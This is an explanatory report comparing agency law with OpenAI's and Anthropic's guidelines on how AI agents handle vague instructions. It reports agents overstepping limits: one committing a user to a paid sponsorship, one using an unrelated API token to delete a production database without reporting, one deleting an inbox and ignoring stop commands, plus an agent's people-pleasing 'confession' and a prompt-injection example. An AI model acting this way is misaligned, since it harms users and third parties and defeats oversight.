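# What AI agent designers owe users who give vague instructions: asking, acting cautiously or refusing

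## What can go wrong when an AI agent acts on a vague instruction?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools, such as files, an email account, a payment service or a company's servers. While a chatbot can draft a message for the user to send, an agent can also send it. People instruct agents as they would a colleague, and they leave out many details. "Clean up my email" could mean deleting old newsletters, filing everything into folders or emptying the inbox. If the agent picks the wrong meaning and permanently deletes messages, the user loses them because of a choice they never saw.

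Several businesses affect how the agent behaves at that moment. The model developer trains the language model. The harness maker writes the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and determines which of them need the user's approval. The deployer offers or runs an agent built on someone else's model. "Designer" here means any of the three, and one company may fill more than one role. It is unsettled whether a reasonable designer must build agents that ask, act cautiously or refuse before a step that nobody can undo, or may let them guess.

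### How one sentence becomes a chain of actions

On its own, a language model only produces text. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns the text into action. The model proposes a step, known as a tool call, which can be a command, a file edit or a request to an outside service. A program called the harness runs it and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step, until the work is finished. Some harnesses wait for the user's approval before every action, some approve low-risk edits automatically, and some run everything without waiting for approval.

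An agent has to break a goal into smaller ones before its first tool call. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week. The agent might search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without further input from the user. To do so, it has to decide whether a six-hour layover is acceptable, whether the price should include a suitcase and whether a non-refundable ticket will do, none of which the user mentioned.

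Small errors also add up. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat's warning that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over twenty. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all twenty steps right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. The chance of success is higher when the agent can notice a mistake and go back, but it can't easily do that after an irreversible step, meaning an action that is impossible, very difficult or very expensive to undo.

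### What an instruction can leave open

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open which operation to perform, which object to perform it on, or how broad or destructive the operation may be. Ji and colleagues make similar distinctions. In their tests on software operations, agents that went ahead acted outside the permitted target or scope more than half the time.

In the email example, the action is open because "clean up" could mean delete, archive, sort or unsubscribe. The target is open because the user may have two accounts and hasn't said which messages are clutter. The limits are open because the instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may empty the trash folder, change a mailbox that colleagues share, or write to senders in the user's name. Clarifying one of these doesn't clarify the others. "Delete the newsletters from before 2024" makes the action clear and the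 target fairly clear, but leaves open whether the deletion should be permanent.

An instruction can be vague in two ways. Its wording may be ambiguous, as when "delete the old one" could refer to any of three files. A model can detect this from the instruction itself, list the candidates and ask. Or the wording may be clear but leave out something the agent needs, as when a user asks for a speaking slot without mentioning a budget. The agent then has to notice that the budget is missing when it starts to matter, which may be forty tool calls later. The agent can look up some missing facts itself, such as which server a file is on, but others are known only to the user.

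How much a gap in an instruction matters depends on the blast radius, or how far the effects of a mistaken action spread. A wrong guess in a private test folder wastes a few minutes, but the same guess on a system that other businesses rely on can stop their work for a day.

### The Davos sponsorship

In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco start-up, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the yearly gathering of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. One evening before bed, he asked an AI agent to arrange it. The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation product from the start-up Shortwave. The fullest account is The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a March 2026 New York Times story.

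While Heyneman slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected to the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking spot for him, or at least coffee with people he hoped to meet. After a long exchange with a Swiss businessman, it secured a speaking spot by agreeing to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros just to attend.

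His exact instructions are in dispute. The Times reported that the agent went against his original instructions. Andrew Lee, the founder of both Shortwave and Tasklet, gave a different explanation in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, saying that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Neither outlet printed the prompt. Yao thinks the agent exceeded its authority but concedes that a user may authorise broad outreach while intending only meetings or a speaking slot, so ordinary language about authority can support either reading.

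The size of the loss is also a little uncertain. Hoffman (2026) interviewed Heyneman that same week for *An entrepreneur’s 13 hours in Davos jail*, about his unrelated arrest over a suspicious-looking gadget. Heyneman mentioned 1,800 euros for one roundtable, but the published interview doesn't cover the agent's deal, so the two sums may well be for different things.

The dispute over the prompt matters less to a designer because the same safeguard would have worked whether Heyneman forbade spending and the agent disobeyed, he never mentioned money, or he gave two conflicting orders. If the harness had held back any promise of payment until he approved it, he would at worst have had an unanswered offer in the morning.

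### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task for the company in "staging", a test copy of the software where developers try out changes. The live version, which holds customers' real data, is called "production". The agent ran in Cursor, a widely used programming tool, and used Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The next day, PocketOS's founder described what happened in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

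The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not match, and tried to fix the problem without reporting it. Its fix was to delete a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a string of characters that works as a digital key, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway a single request, which Railway's system carried out at once with no confirmation step. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume turned out to hold the production database.

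Crane wrote that the backups were stored in the same volume and were lost with it. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, its clients had no record of who the customers at their counters were, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the stray token, the single request and the lack of any undo, and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Crane said that every Railway token carried full powers, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed, though the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway keeps separate off-site copies, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.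 Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that restoring the data took 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected. When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting more than 30 hours for a clear answer. The deletion proved reversible, but neither the agent nor Crane had any information showing that it would be.

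It is also unresolved who was to blame. Crane faulted both Cursor and Railway. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that someone had given a token with full permissions. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had issued a public statement.

Accounts differ on whether PocketOS is a case of vague instruction. Ji and colleagues treat it as one because the user meant the instruction to apply only to staging, but the instruction did not enforce that limit. Crane gives a harsher account, in which the agent had explicit safety rules and broke them. Part of his evidence is a "confession" that the agent wrote when he asked for an explanation, in which it listed the rules and admitted to guessing. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted because, as Live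 Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, these systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and they tend to please the person asking.

The confession is better evidence of what the rules contained. Gizmodo took the lines in capitals to be instructions that the agent had apparently received, and Crane wrote that they matched Cursor's documented rules and his own. One of them prohibits destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and a deletion request to Railway is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover what happened. Its purpose plainly did, and a careful human programmer would have stopped. The agent had a standing rule against one kind of destruction but none about what to do when a login fails, so the case falls between disobeying an instruction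 and having none.

### Five ways to handle "clean up my email"

Designers have several options for preventing such losses. They are easiest to compare using the inbox example, which also appears in OpenAI's guidelines for its own models.

- The agent can ask first. It puts a clarification to the user, a question about what the instruction means: should old mail go, or just move out of the inbox? This costs the user a few seconds if the user is there. Heyneman was asleep.
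- It can show a preview. The agent works out what it would do, lists the 3,000 messages it would remove, and waits. This is a confirmation: the user approves a stated action and doesn't have to explain anything. Lee recommends something close to it, telling the Times that a bot may draft as many emails as it wants so long as it checks before sending one.
- It can archive instead of deleting. That is a conservative reading: among the plausible meanings of the instruction, the one that does least damage if it is wrong. Archived messages leave the inbox and remain searchable, so a user who wanted them deleted has lost very little. The company behind a tool can get a similar effect from its own side. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains, deletions that arrive through its programming interface stay reversible for 48 hours.
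- It can refuse, either the whole job or the dangerous part of it. An agent might sort the newsletters and decline to delete anything. Refusing the whole job protects every message and leaves the user with the same full inbox as before.
- It can guess: take the likeliest meaning and get on with it. For sorting mail into folders this is probably the right design, since a wrong folder is easy to put right. The trouble starts when the guess includes permanent deletion.

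Where designers put a safeguard matters as much as which safeguard they choose. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, learned this in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She had clearly told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit, and her instruction was lost in the process. The agent started deleting emails. She typed "Do not do that" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the agent kept going, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Goldman reports that she lost the entire inbox, while the Times reports that she lost thousands of messages.

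Yue had chosen to have a preview, but that requirement existed only as a sentence in the conversation. A harness that blocks deletion until the user presses a button works even if the model loses that sentence. Crane drew the same lesson from PocketOS and called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete on its own.

### Good practice, promises and law

Three legal terms come up whenever such losses lead to a claim. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, which harms someone to whom the careless party owed a duty. Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, sometimes without proof that anyone was careless. A design defect is a fault in the design, shared by every unit, rather than an error in making one unit. In a negligence claim against a harness maker, a court would look at what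 the company's people knew and did. In a design-defect claim, many US courts would compare the product with a safer version the company could feasibly have built, and an agent that asks, previews or archives is an obvious candidate.

Good practice, a company's promises and the law set separate standards for an agent. Lee's advice about drafts is a non-binding opinion on good practice. Cursor's documentation is closer to a promise. Crane quotes a passage from it about guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy a production environment. If those guardrails fail, a customer may have a complaint, even if no other careful company would have offered them. The law sets a minimum that applies even if a company promised nothing, and it may be lower than what the best designers already do. Industry practice and a company's statements can both help a court decide how much care was reasonable,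 but neither settles the question.

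## When must a human agent ask what an instruction means?

Courts were ruling on vague instructions under the law of agency long before AI agents existed. This law covers people and businesses that act for others, such as brokers, solicitors and banks. The person who gives the instruction is the principal, and whoever carries it out is the agent. Unlike software, a human agent owes legal duties and can pay damages.

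### Four hundred tons of sugar

The oldest leading case is Ireland v Livingston. Livingston ordered 500 tons of sugar from the Ireland firm, commission agents in Mauritius, with a price limit that included freight and insurance. The order added that 50 tons more or less would not matter if that helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm shipped 400 tons, and the two sides disputed whether the order allowed so small a cargo. An appeal court sided with Livingston, but in April 1872 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision and held that the 400 tons fulfilled the order.

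The resulting rule protects the agent. An old manual, *Secretarial practice*, repeats it: if an order is "susceptible of two different meanings" and the agent in good faith acts on one of them, the principal cannot disown the act on the ground that he meant the other. American judges reasoned the same way. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York shipping dispute from 1893, the court remarked in passing that if the disputed phrase had appeared in agents' instructions, they would not have been liable for reading it in good faith. An instruction to "sit in and plug for us" at a meeting of creditors is about as vague as "clean up my email", and a North Carolina court accepted the agent's reading of it.

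The rule suited a sugar buyer in Mauritius. Livingston chose the words of the instruction and could have made them clearer. If the buyer had written to ask what Livingston meant, the answer would have taken weeks to arrive, and the price of sugar could have changed in the meantime.

Ireland v Livingston deals with instructions that have more than one meaning. English law has a different default for instructions that leave something out. An agent with general instructions may act only in the usual way for that kind of business, so the agent can follow custom without having to ask. A stockbroker told to sell shares may not sell them on credit, because brokers don't usually do that. An agent hired to find a buyer for an estate may describe the property but may not collect the purchase money. AI agents have hardly any such customs yet. When a user asks for a speaking slot in Davos, for example,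 there is no settled practice on how much of the user's money an AI agent may promise in return.

### When the agent should ask first

In European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff accepted that agents normally expect to act on their instructions without further discussion. But he said that if an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document" and time permits, "it may well be right" for the agent to have the principal clarify the instruction before acting. He mentioned modern communications as a reason. By the 1980s, an agent in London could reach a client abroad in minutes.

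The current English statement of the law is Lord Leggatt's (2023) UK Supreme Court judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, which explains when a bank acting as its customer's agent must use care. Where the contract fixes exactly what the bank must do, the bank breaks the contract if it doesn't do it, and no question of care arises. Where an instruction leaves the bank some choice, or leaves it unclear what the customer wants, the bank must act as a reasonably skilful and careful banker would. *Ireland v Livingston* still protects an agent who honestly and reasonably adopts one meaning, but only if it was reasonable to rely on that meaning without asking.

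Later in the judgment, Lord Leggatt went further than Goff's "may well be right". He wrote that a bank that carries out a patently ambiguous order without trying to clarify it breaches its duty of care and also acts outside its mandate, the authority the customer gave it. He made the remark as a comparison while discussing dishonest signatories, and the outcome of the appeal did not depend on it, but it is still a strong indication of the view of a unanimous court.

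Mrs Philipp's own instructions were clear. Fraudsters had persuaded her and her husband to send £700,000, the bulk of their life savings, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each of the two transfers, and she confirmed both. She later argued that the bank should have refused to pay while it had reason to suspect a fraud. The court disagreed and held that when a valid order leaves no room for interpretation, the duty of care does not apply and the bank must pay. She had intended the payments, even though she would not have made them if she had known the truth.

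So in English agency law, the duty to ask arises from doubt about the instruction, and a large, irrecoverable loss does not create it by itself. If a user tells an AI agent to permanently delete every message from before 2024, and the agent has no reason to doubt the order, these cases do not support delaying the deletion. The two telephone calls also show that confirmation establishes only that a person wants the action, because someone who is wrong about the facts will confirm just as readily.

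There may be an exception when the agent learns something that the person giving the order may not have known. Lord Leggatt discussed an Australian judgment, Ryan v Bank of New South Wales (1978), which gives the example of a carrier who is told to leave goods on a particular loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. Obeying would be unreasonable, and the Australian judge thought that a bank should likewise hold back if a reasonable banker would know that the customers would not want the order carried out if they knew what the bank knew. The Supreme Court reached no final view on that test. An AI agent can easily be in the carrier's position, for example when its user tells it to delete the old folder and it finds the only copy of this year's accounts inside.

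### The cheque with the wrong number

Some instructions look clear until the agent tries to carry them out. In a 1926 English court case, a customer of the Westminster Bank had sent a telegram telling it not to pay a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque when it arrived.

In *Westminster Bank Ltd v Hilton*, Lord Atkinson described a cheque as an order from a principal to an agent to pay out the principal's money. The bank therefore had one order to pay the cheque in dispute and another to stop a very similar one. The Court of Appeal held that the similarity should have made the bank wonder whether the customer had got the number wrong, and that it should have asked him before paying. The House of Lords did not question that the bank owed a duty of care, but found no breach on these facts.

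Both conclusions are defensible. The matching payee and sum strongly suggested a slip. But the number is the surest way to tell one cheque from another, and a customer who has stopped a cheque may well write a new one to the same person for the same amount. Refusing to pay was also risky, since a bank that turns away a good cheque can be liable to its customer. The judges agreed on the duty but disagreed about whether the bank had seen enough to trigger it. If a designer's only rule were that the agent should ask when an instruction is unclear, people would have the same disagreement after almost any incident.

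In *Tacking fraud*, an article on banks and payment fraud, the barrister Ian Bergson (2026) argues that a bank has to inquire only when something it knows calls for an inquiry. Bergson was one of Barclays' lawyers in the Philipp case, so he is not neutral, but the Court of Appeal took a similar view in Giwa v JNFX (2025), a case about relying on someone else's agent. Bergson cites a Privy Council decision on how much doubt is enough to require an inquiry when a bank receives the proceeds of fraud. The judges required a "serious possibility" that someone else had a right to the money, which is more than a bare possibility and less than a probability.

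Bergson also describes an area where the courts have largely replaced this kind of judgement with a fixed procedure. When one person guarantees another's debt in a non-commercial transaction, as when a wife puts up the family home for her husband's loan, the lender must take prescribed steps in case someone has improperly pressured the guarantor, whether or not anything looks suspicious. A harness that requires confirmation before every permanent deletion works similarly, so nobody has to argue afterwards about what the agent should have noticed.

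### The American rule

The usual reference in the United States is the Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics. Courts often follow it, though they are not required to.

Under section 44 of the second version, from 1958, an agent's authority to act on an ambiguous order depends on whether he should notice the ambiguity. If he has no notice of the facts that make the order ambiguous, he has authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, even if he turns out to be wrong. If he should realise that the order is ambiguous, he has authority only to do what the principal actually intended, except in an emergency. He may still guess in that case, but he bears the risk of being wrong, which gives him a good reason to ask.

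The third version, from 2006, has a more general test in section 2.02. An agent may do what he reasonably understands the principal to want when he decides how to act. If he knows what the principal means by a phrase, he must go by that meaning. Otherwise he must read the instruction as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty of loyalty to the principal. The section's comments add that a reasonable agent would doubt that loose wording covers an act with serious legal consequences of its own, such as pledging the principal's property. On that reasoning, a human assistant in the place of Heyneman's agent should have hesitated before committing him to a paid sponsorship.

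### When a computer reads the order

The human cases closest to a software designer's position involve banks that used computers to process stop-payment orders. In March 1976 the president of an electronics company telephoned Fidelity Bank to stop a check for $1,844.98. He gave the amount as $1,844.48, but his other details were essentially correct. The bank's computer searched for stopped checks by amount alone, so the 50-cent error let the check through.

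In *FJS Electronics, Inc. v. Fidelity Bank* (1981), a Pennsylvania appeal court held that the bank had still had a reasonable opportunity to stop payment. The court rejected Fidelity's argument that customers had to comply with its procedures whether or not it had told them what those were. *Parr v. Security National Bank* (1984) quotes the court's reasoning that Fidelity "made a choice" when it adopted a technique that checked only the amount, evidently because it saw benefits in doing so. A clerk comparing the check with the stop order might have spotted the match and telephoned the customer. Fidelity's system gave nobody that chance, and the court did not accept the system's limitations as an excuse.

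Other courts reached similar results. *Staff Serv. Assocs., Inc. v. Midlantic Nat'l Bank* (1985), which reviews the American cases, describes one from Connecticut in which the customer misstated the amount by $100. The judge treated the error as trivial because the customer had given four other details correctly. In Ontario, a bank lost after its computer missed a cheque for $10,853 that the customer had described as one for $10,800. A bank's defence also failed in England in *Burnett v Westminster Bank Ltd* (1965), where a customer had crossed out one branch's name on a cheque and written in another's. He told the new branch not to pay it, but the computer couldn't read the handwriting and sent the cheque to the old branch, which paid.

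Banks have won some of these disputes. Parr mentions an earlier case in which the court found the customer's description too inaccurate for the bank to act on. In *Tidal Energy Ltd v Bank of Scotland Plc* (2014), a customer gave a supplier's correct name with a stranger's account number, and the receiving bank did not check the name. A majority of the Court of Appeal decided for Bank of Scotland, reasoning that customers who use that payment system accept its normal practice of matching only numbers. The American decisions rest on the wording of a statute about stop orders, so they are not statements of general agency law.

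One of the courts discussed in the Staff Service judgment admitted that its ruling put a burden on banks, but said a bank could avoid liability by telling the customer, at the time of the stop order, that it needed an exact description. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to tell the user, when given the instruction, something like "I can't tell which of these files are still in use." A warning in the terms of service would reach the user much too early to help.

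### What makes a question necessary

Whether an agent should have asked depends on much the same few facts in each case. In Barclays Bank v Quincecare, an earlier case about a company chairman who stole from his own company, the judge listed several things that may bear on whether a bank should make inquiries. They include the amount, how urgently the customer needs the transfer, any unusual features, and the means available for asking. Lord Leggatt quoted the list with approval and added that what reasonable care requires also depends on the huge number of payments banks handle and the speed customers expect.

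Visible ambiguity matters most because the other facts are relevant only when it is present. The inbox instruction is ambiguous on its face. The PocketOS case involved a different kind of doubt, similar to the one in Hilton, because nothing in the agent's task indicated that deleting a volume was the way to fix a failed login.

Time and ease of contact usually favour asking when the agent is software. An AI agent can put a question on the user's screen with almost no effort, while the Mauritius firm would have had to send a letter overseas. If the user is asleep, as Heyneman was, the agent can often wait until morning or work on other parts of the job. The PocketOS task did not require an immediate deletion. But in a real emergency, such as when a disk is filling up and about to bring down a hospital's booking system, the agent may have to choose the least harmful fix it can find and report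 it afterwards, much as section 44 of the Restatement allows.

The higher the stakes, the less doubt a careful person will tolerate before asking what an instruction means. Few people would phone a client to ask which of two folders a newsletter belongs in, but most would phone before destroying the client's only copy of something. A large volume of work is a reason to ask less often. A bank that phoned every customer about every payment would be hard to use and not careful in any useful sense, and the same is true of an AI agent that asked about every file.

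### How far the cases carry over to software

An AI agent owes no duties and has no money to pay damages, so responsibility has to fall on a business behind it. That business is often not the user's agent either. Barclays owed Mrs Philipp duties because it had contracted to make payments on her instructions. A deployer that offers to manage someone's inbox is in a fairly similar position. A model developer whose model reaches the user through two other companies may have no contract with that user.

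A designer also knows less than a bank clerk who can see that the telegram in front of him is confusing. The designer never sees the particular instruction and knows only that some users will sometimes send unclear ones. If, as Bergson argues, the duty to inquire depends on facts that the agent actually has, a designer could say that it never had them. The stop-order cases are the best answer. Fidelity's staff did not know that the check in front of them was the stopped one, because the bank had chosen a system that could not identify it, and the court held the bank responsible for that choice. This answer is weaker when one company writes the software and another promises the service, because Fidelity both chose the system and promised the service.

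The agency cases are hard to apply to third parties because they mostly decide whether the principal or the agent should bear a loss. The people at the rental counters who suffered from the PocketOS deletion had given no instructions to anyone. In a 2022 appeal from the Isle of Man, the Privy Council held that a bank's duty to guard against fraudulent payment orders extended only to its customer, and not to the beneficial owner of the money in the account, who had no contract with the bank. An outsider hurt by an AI agent would need a different kind of claim, such as negligence.

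Ireland v Livingston protects an agent who acts honestly and reasonably. That test is harder to apply when the agent is a program, because it is unclear what honesty would mean for a language model. A court could still ask whether a careful person would have acted on the model's reading of the instruction without checking it.

The cases remain useful for judging a designer, even though the designer is nobody's agent. The judges' disagreement about the telegram in Hilton was about what a competent person does with a doubtful order, and a designer faces the same problem when deciding what an AI agent should do. A designer may have good reasons to depart from the human standard, since people use these agents partly to avoid answering questions all day. But if the agent permanently deletes mail on a guess while the user is sitting at the keyboard, the designer will have to explain why the agent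 didn't ask first, as a careful clerk would have.

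## What do developers' own guidelines say about vague instructions?

Some model developers have written down how they think a careful agent should handle vague instructions. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), one of the most detailed of these documents, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave in ChatGPT and in products that other businesses build on them. Some of it is commentary for human readers, and the rest is instructions to the model. OpenAI has revised it repeatedly. The clauses described first come from the version of 27 October 2025, and the latest version, of 29 October 2026, changed some of them.

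### Caution when the user's goal is unclear

The 2025 version lists three broad kinds of risk, one of which is that a model pursues the wrong goal because it has misunderstood the task. OpenAI's example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should work out which of its actions depend on an assumption about what the user wants, and ask questions when appropriate. Deleting the files depends far more on such an assumption than listing them does.

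In conversation, a model that can't tell what the user means may make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask. OpenAI has a stricter rule for agents. When the user's goals or values are unclear, the agent should lean towards caution, "minimizing expected irreversible costs" from a misunderstanding. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that a user who said "clean up my email" wanted to keep all 3,000 old messages. Permanent deletion has an expected cost of 150 messages. Archiving can be undone, so its expected irreversible cost is zero, and the rule favours it even if the user probably wanted the messages gone. The rule gives the agent no reason to hesitate over sorting mail, because it counts only irreversible costs.

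OpenAI also lists situations in which the model should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. The instruction may not fit what the user otherwise seems to want. The user may have made a slip, such as leaving out the word "not". Or someone else may have written the instruction, as when a user pastes in a web page that contains an order to forward private emails. The Hilton case involved a slip of the second kind, a wrong cheque number, and OpenAI's answer is closer to the Court of Appeal's view that the bank should have asked.

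### Agreeing on limits before the work starts

An agent on a long job can't stop at every doubtful point, so OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on a "scope of autonomy". The scope sets which smaller goals the agent may pursue, how much time, money and access it may use, and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, with flights and a hotel near Canary Wharf, through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the model sends a short list of what it proposes to do, including a $4,000 budget, a 24-hour deadline and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections.

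The scope should also be a structured record, with entries such as the maximum cost and the permitted tools, so that the platform running the agent can check and enforce it. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. Such a record could have held a spending limit for Heyneman's agent and the instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost. OpenAI warns in the same document that ChatGPT cuts very long conversations and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

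If the agent can't finish the job within the scope, it must tell the user and seek approval. OpenAI allows no exception for cases where going further seems to be in the user's interest. When the PocketOS agent's login failed in staging, it looked for another key and used it without telling the user or seeking approval.

### Backups, dry runs and the email example

Even within the agreed scope, the agent should keep its side effects small, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI counts purchases, sent emails, deleted files and wider access permissions as side effects. The agent should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, ideally ones it can reverse itself rather than leaving the repair to the user. Before an irreversible step, it should consider making a backup, doing a dry run (which shows what a command would do without doing it) and recording its actions and how to reverse them. These precautions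 require none of the user's attention, so the complaint that agents ask too many questions is no reason to leave them out.

If the user's preferences remain unclear, OpenAI still allows the agent to make reasonable assumptions, provided that the result is acceptable under each plausible meaning of the instructions and avoids significant risks that the user hasn't approved.

The email example comes under this heading. The user's request is more specific than "clean up my email". It tells the model to unsubscribe from newsletters the user doesn't read and delete old promotional emails from the last six months. In the answer OpenAI marks as compliant, the model points out that both steps could be hard to undo if it makes a mistake. It offers to show the user a list of unopened newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them, then asks whether the user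 wants anything handled differently. In the answer marked as a violation, the model agrees and starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk, without showing what it will affect or checking borderline cases.

OpenAI expects more caution from its model here than English agency law requires of a bank. Under the Philipp judgment, a bank must carry out a clear and valid order. The user's order to delete "old" emails "from the last 6 months" is somewhat ambiguous, since it could mean emails older than six months or emails received in the last six months. But the reason given for the model's caution is that the steps are hard to undo, which would apply equally to a perfectly worded order. So for OpenAI, the difficulty of undoing an action can be enough to justify asking the user to confirm it.

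### The same document warns against asking too much

OpenAI also tells its models to assume users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". It accepts that confirming every step of a complex job is often impractical. A good scope should prevent needless interruptions at the start and later on.

Its other objection to constant confirmation is that users who must repeatedly confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. They may then click through the confirmation before a permanent deletion too, so it no longer protects them. Safety is therefore a reason to ask for fewer confirmations of small actions.

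In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has turned on an option that applies code changes automatically and asks for a fix to a memory leak, a fault in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. The model edits the code without asking any questions, then explains what it changed. The product's settings had already established the scope, and a programmer can usually undo an edit to a code file.

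These passages are compatible with the cautious ones as long as the agent can tell a trivial question from an important one. OpenAI offers some help by addressing consequences and reversibility, but sets no threshold. A designer could follow the text and still build an agent that asks too seldom, or one that asks so often that people switch it off.

### Who can switch the caution off

Each clause of the Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer that builds on its models, called a deployer or a harness maker in this report.

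| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds | OpenAI |
| Developer | Businesses building on the model, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; a business can also explicitly override the defaults |
| User | People using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | Higher levels; users can also explicitly override the defaults |
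| Guideline | The Spec | Users and businesses, even by implication |

In the 2025 version, the clauses on unclear intent, the scope of autonomy and side effects were all root-level, as was the clause against trivial questions. A deployer therefore could not cancel any of them by writing "never ask the user anything" into its standing instructions. If two root-level principles truly conflicted, the model was supposed to do nothing by default, which would favour leaving the inbox alone over emptying it on a guess.

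Root authority offers limited protection because the clauses let the user and the deployer agree on a wide scope, within which the agent may do a great deal without asking. The user and the deployer can't remove the agent's duty to limit side effects within that scope or to stop before going beyond it.

The October 2026 revision weakened this protection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, compares the two versions and quotes OpenAI's list of changes, which moves the control of side effects from root level to user level. He regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's answer that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That may be right for a user who wants fast deletions in their own inbox, but the deployer's position has changed more. A deployer's explicit instruction can now override the default, even though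 the user who loses the mail may never have seen that instruction. This strengthens the argument that deployers are responsible for their own settings.

Other parts of the revision favour asking. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, under a new section on context the model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive or when an action is expensive. The example is an agent that pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. Mowshowitz finds a new warning against getting around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. He also quotes OpenAI's objection to a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants.

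The overall direction is harder to judge. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. A model that can do this should need to ask fewer questions, but one that overestimates its ability will make more confident mistakes. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

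### Anthropic and Google

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a long description of the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to seek clarification when they are genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person during long autonomous jobs can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as asking a question and working on something else in the meantime, or making its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care with destructive actions, because the moment just before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

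The constitution also covers an agent that runs into an obstacle, such as a failed test or a denied permission. Anthropic wants Claude to be wary of reasoning that would conveniently let it finish the task, and to be slow to conclude that a safeguard doesn't apply. Under the constitution, Claude may report that the task can't be done as specified. The PocketOS agent faced an obstacle much like those described, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after the constitution.

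Anthropic's August 2025 framework for trustworthy agents gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise some files and finds that it has deleted apparent duplicates and rearranged the whole folder structure. In a later blog post, "Trustworthy agents", Anthropic says it trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's rules would be easier to use in a dispute, because a claimant could compare what an agent did with OpenAI's email example and point to the difference. It would be harder to show that a model departed from a general request for good judgement, although the constitution's passage on destructive actions is specific enough for a claimant to try.

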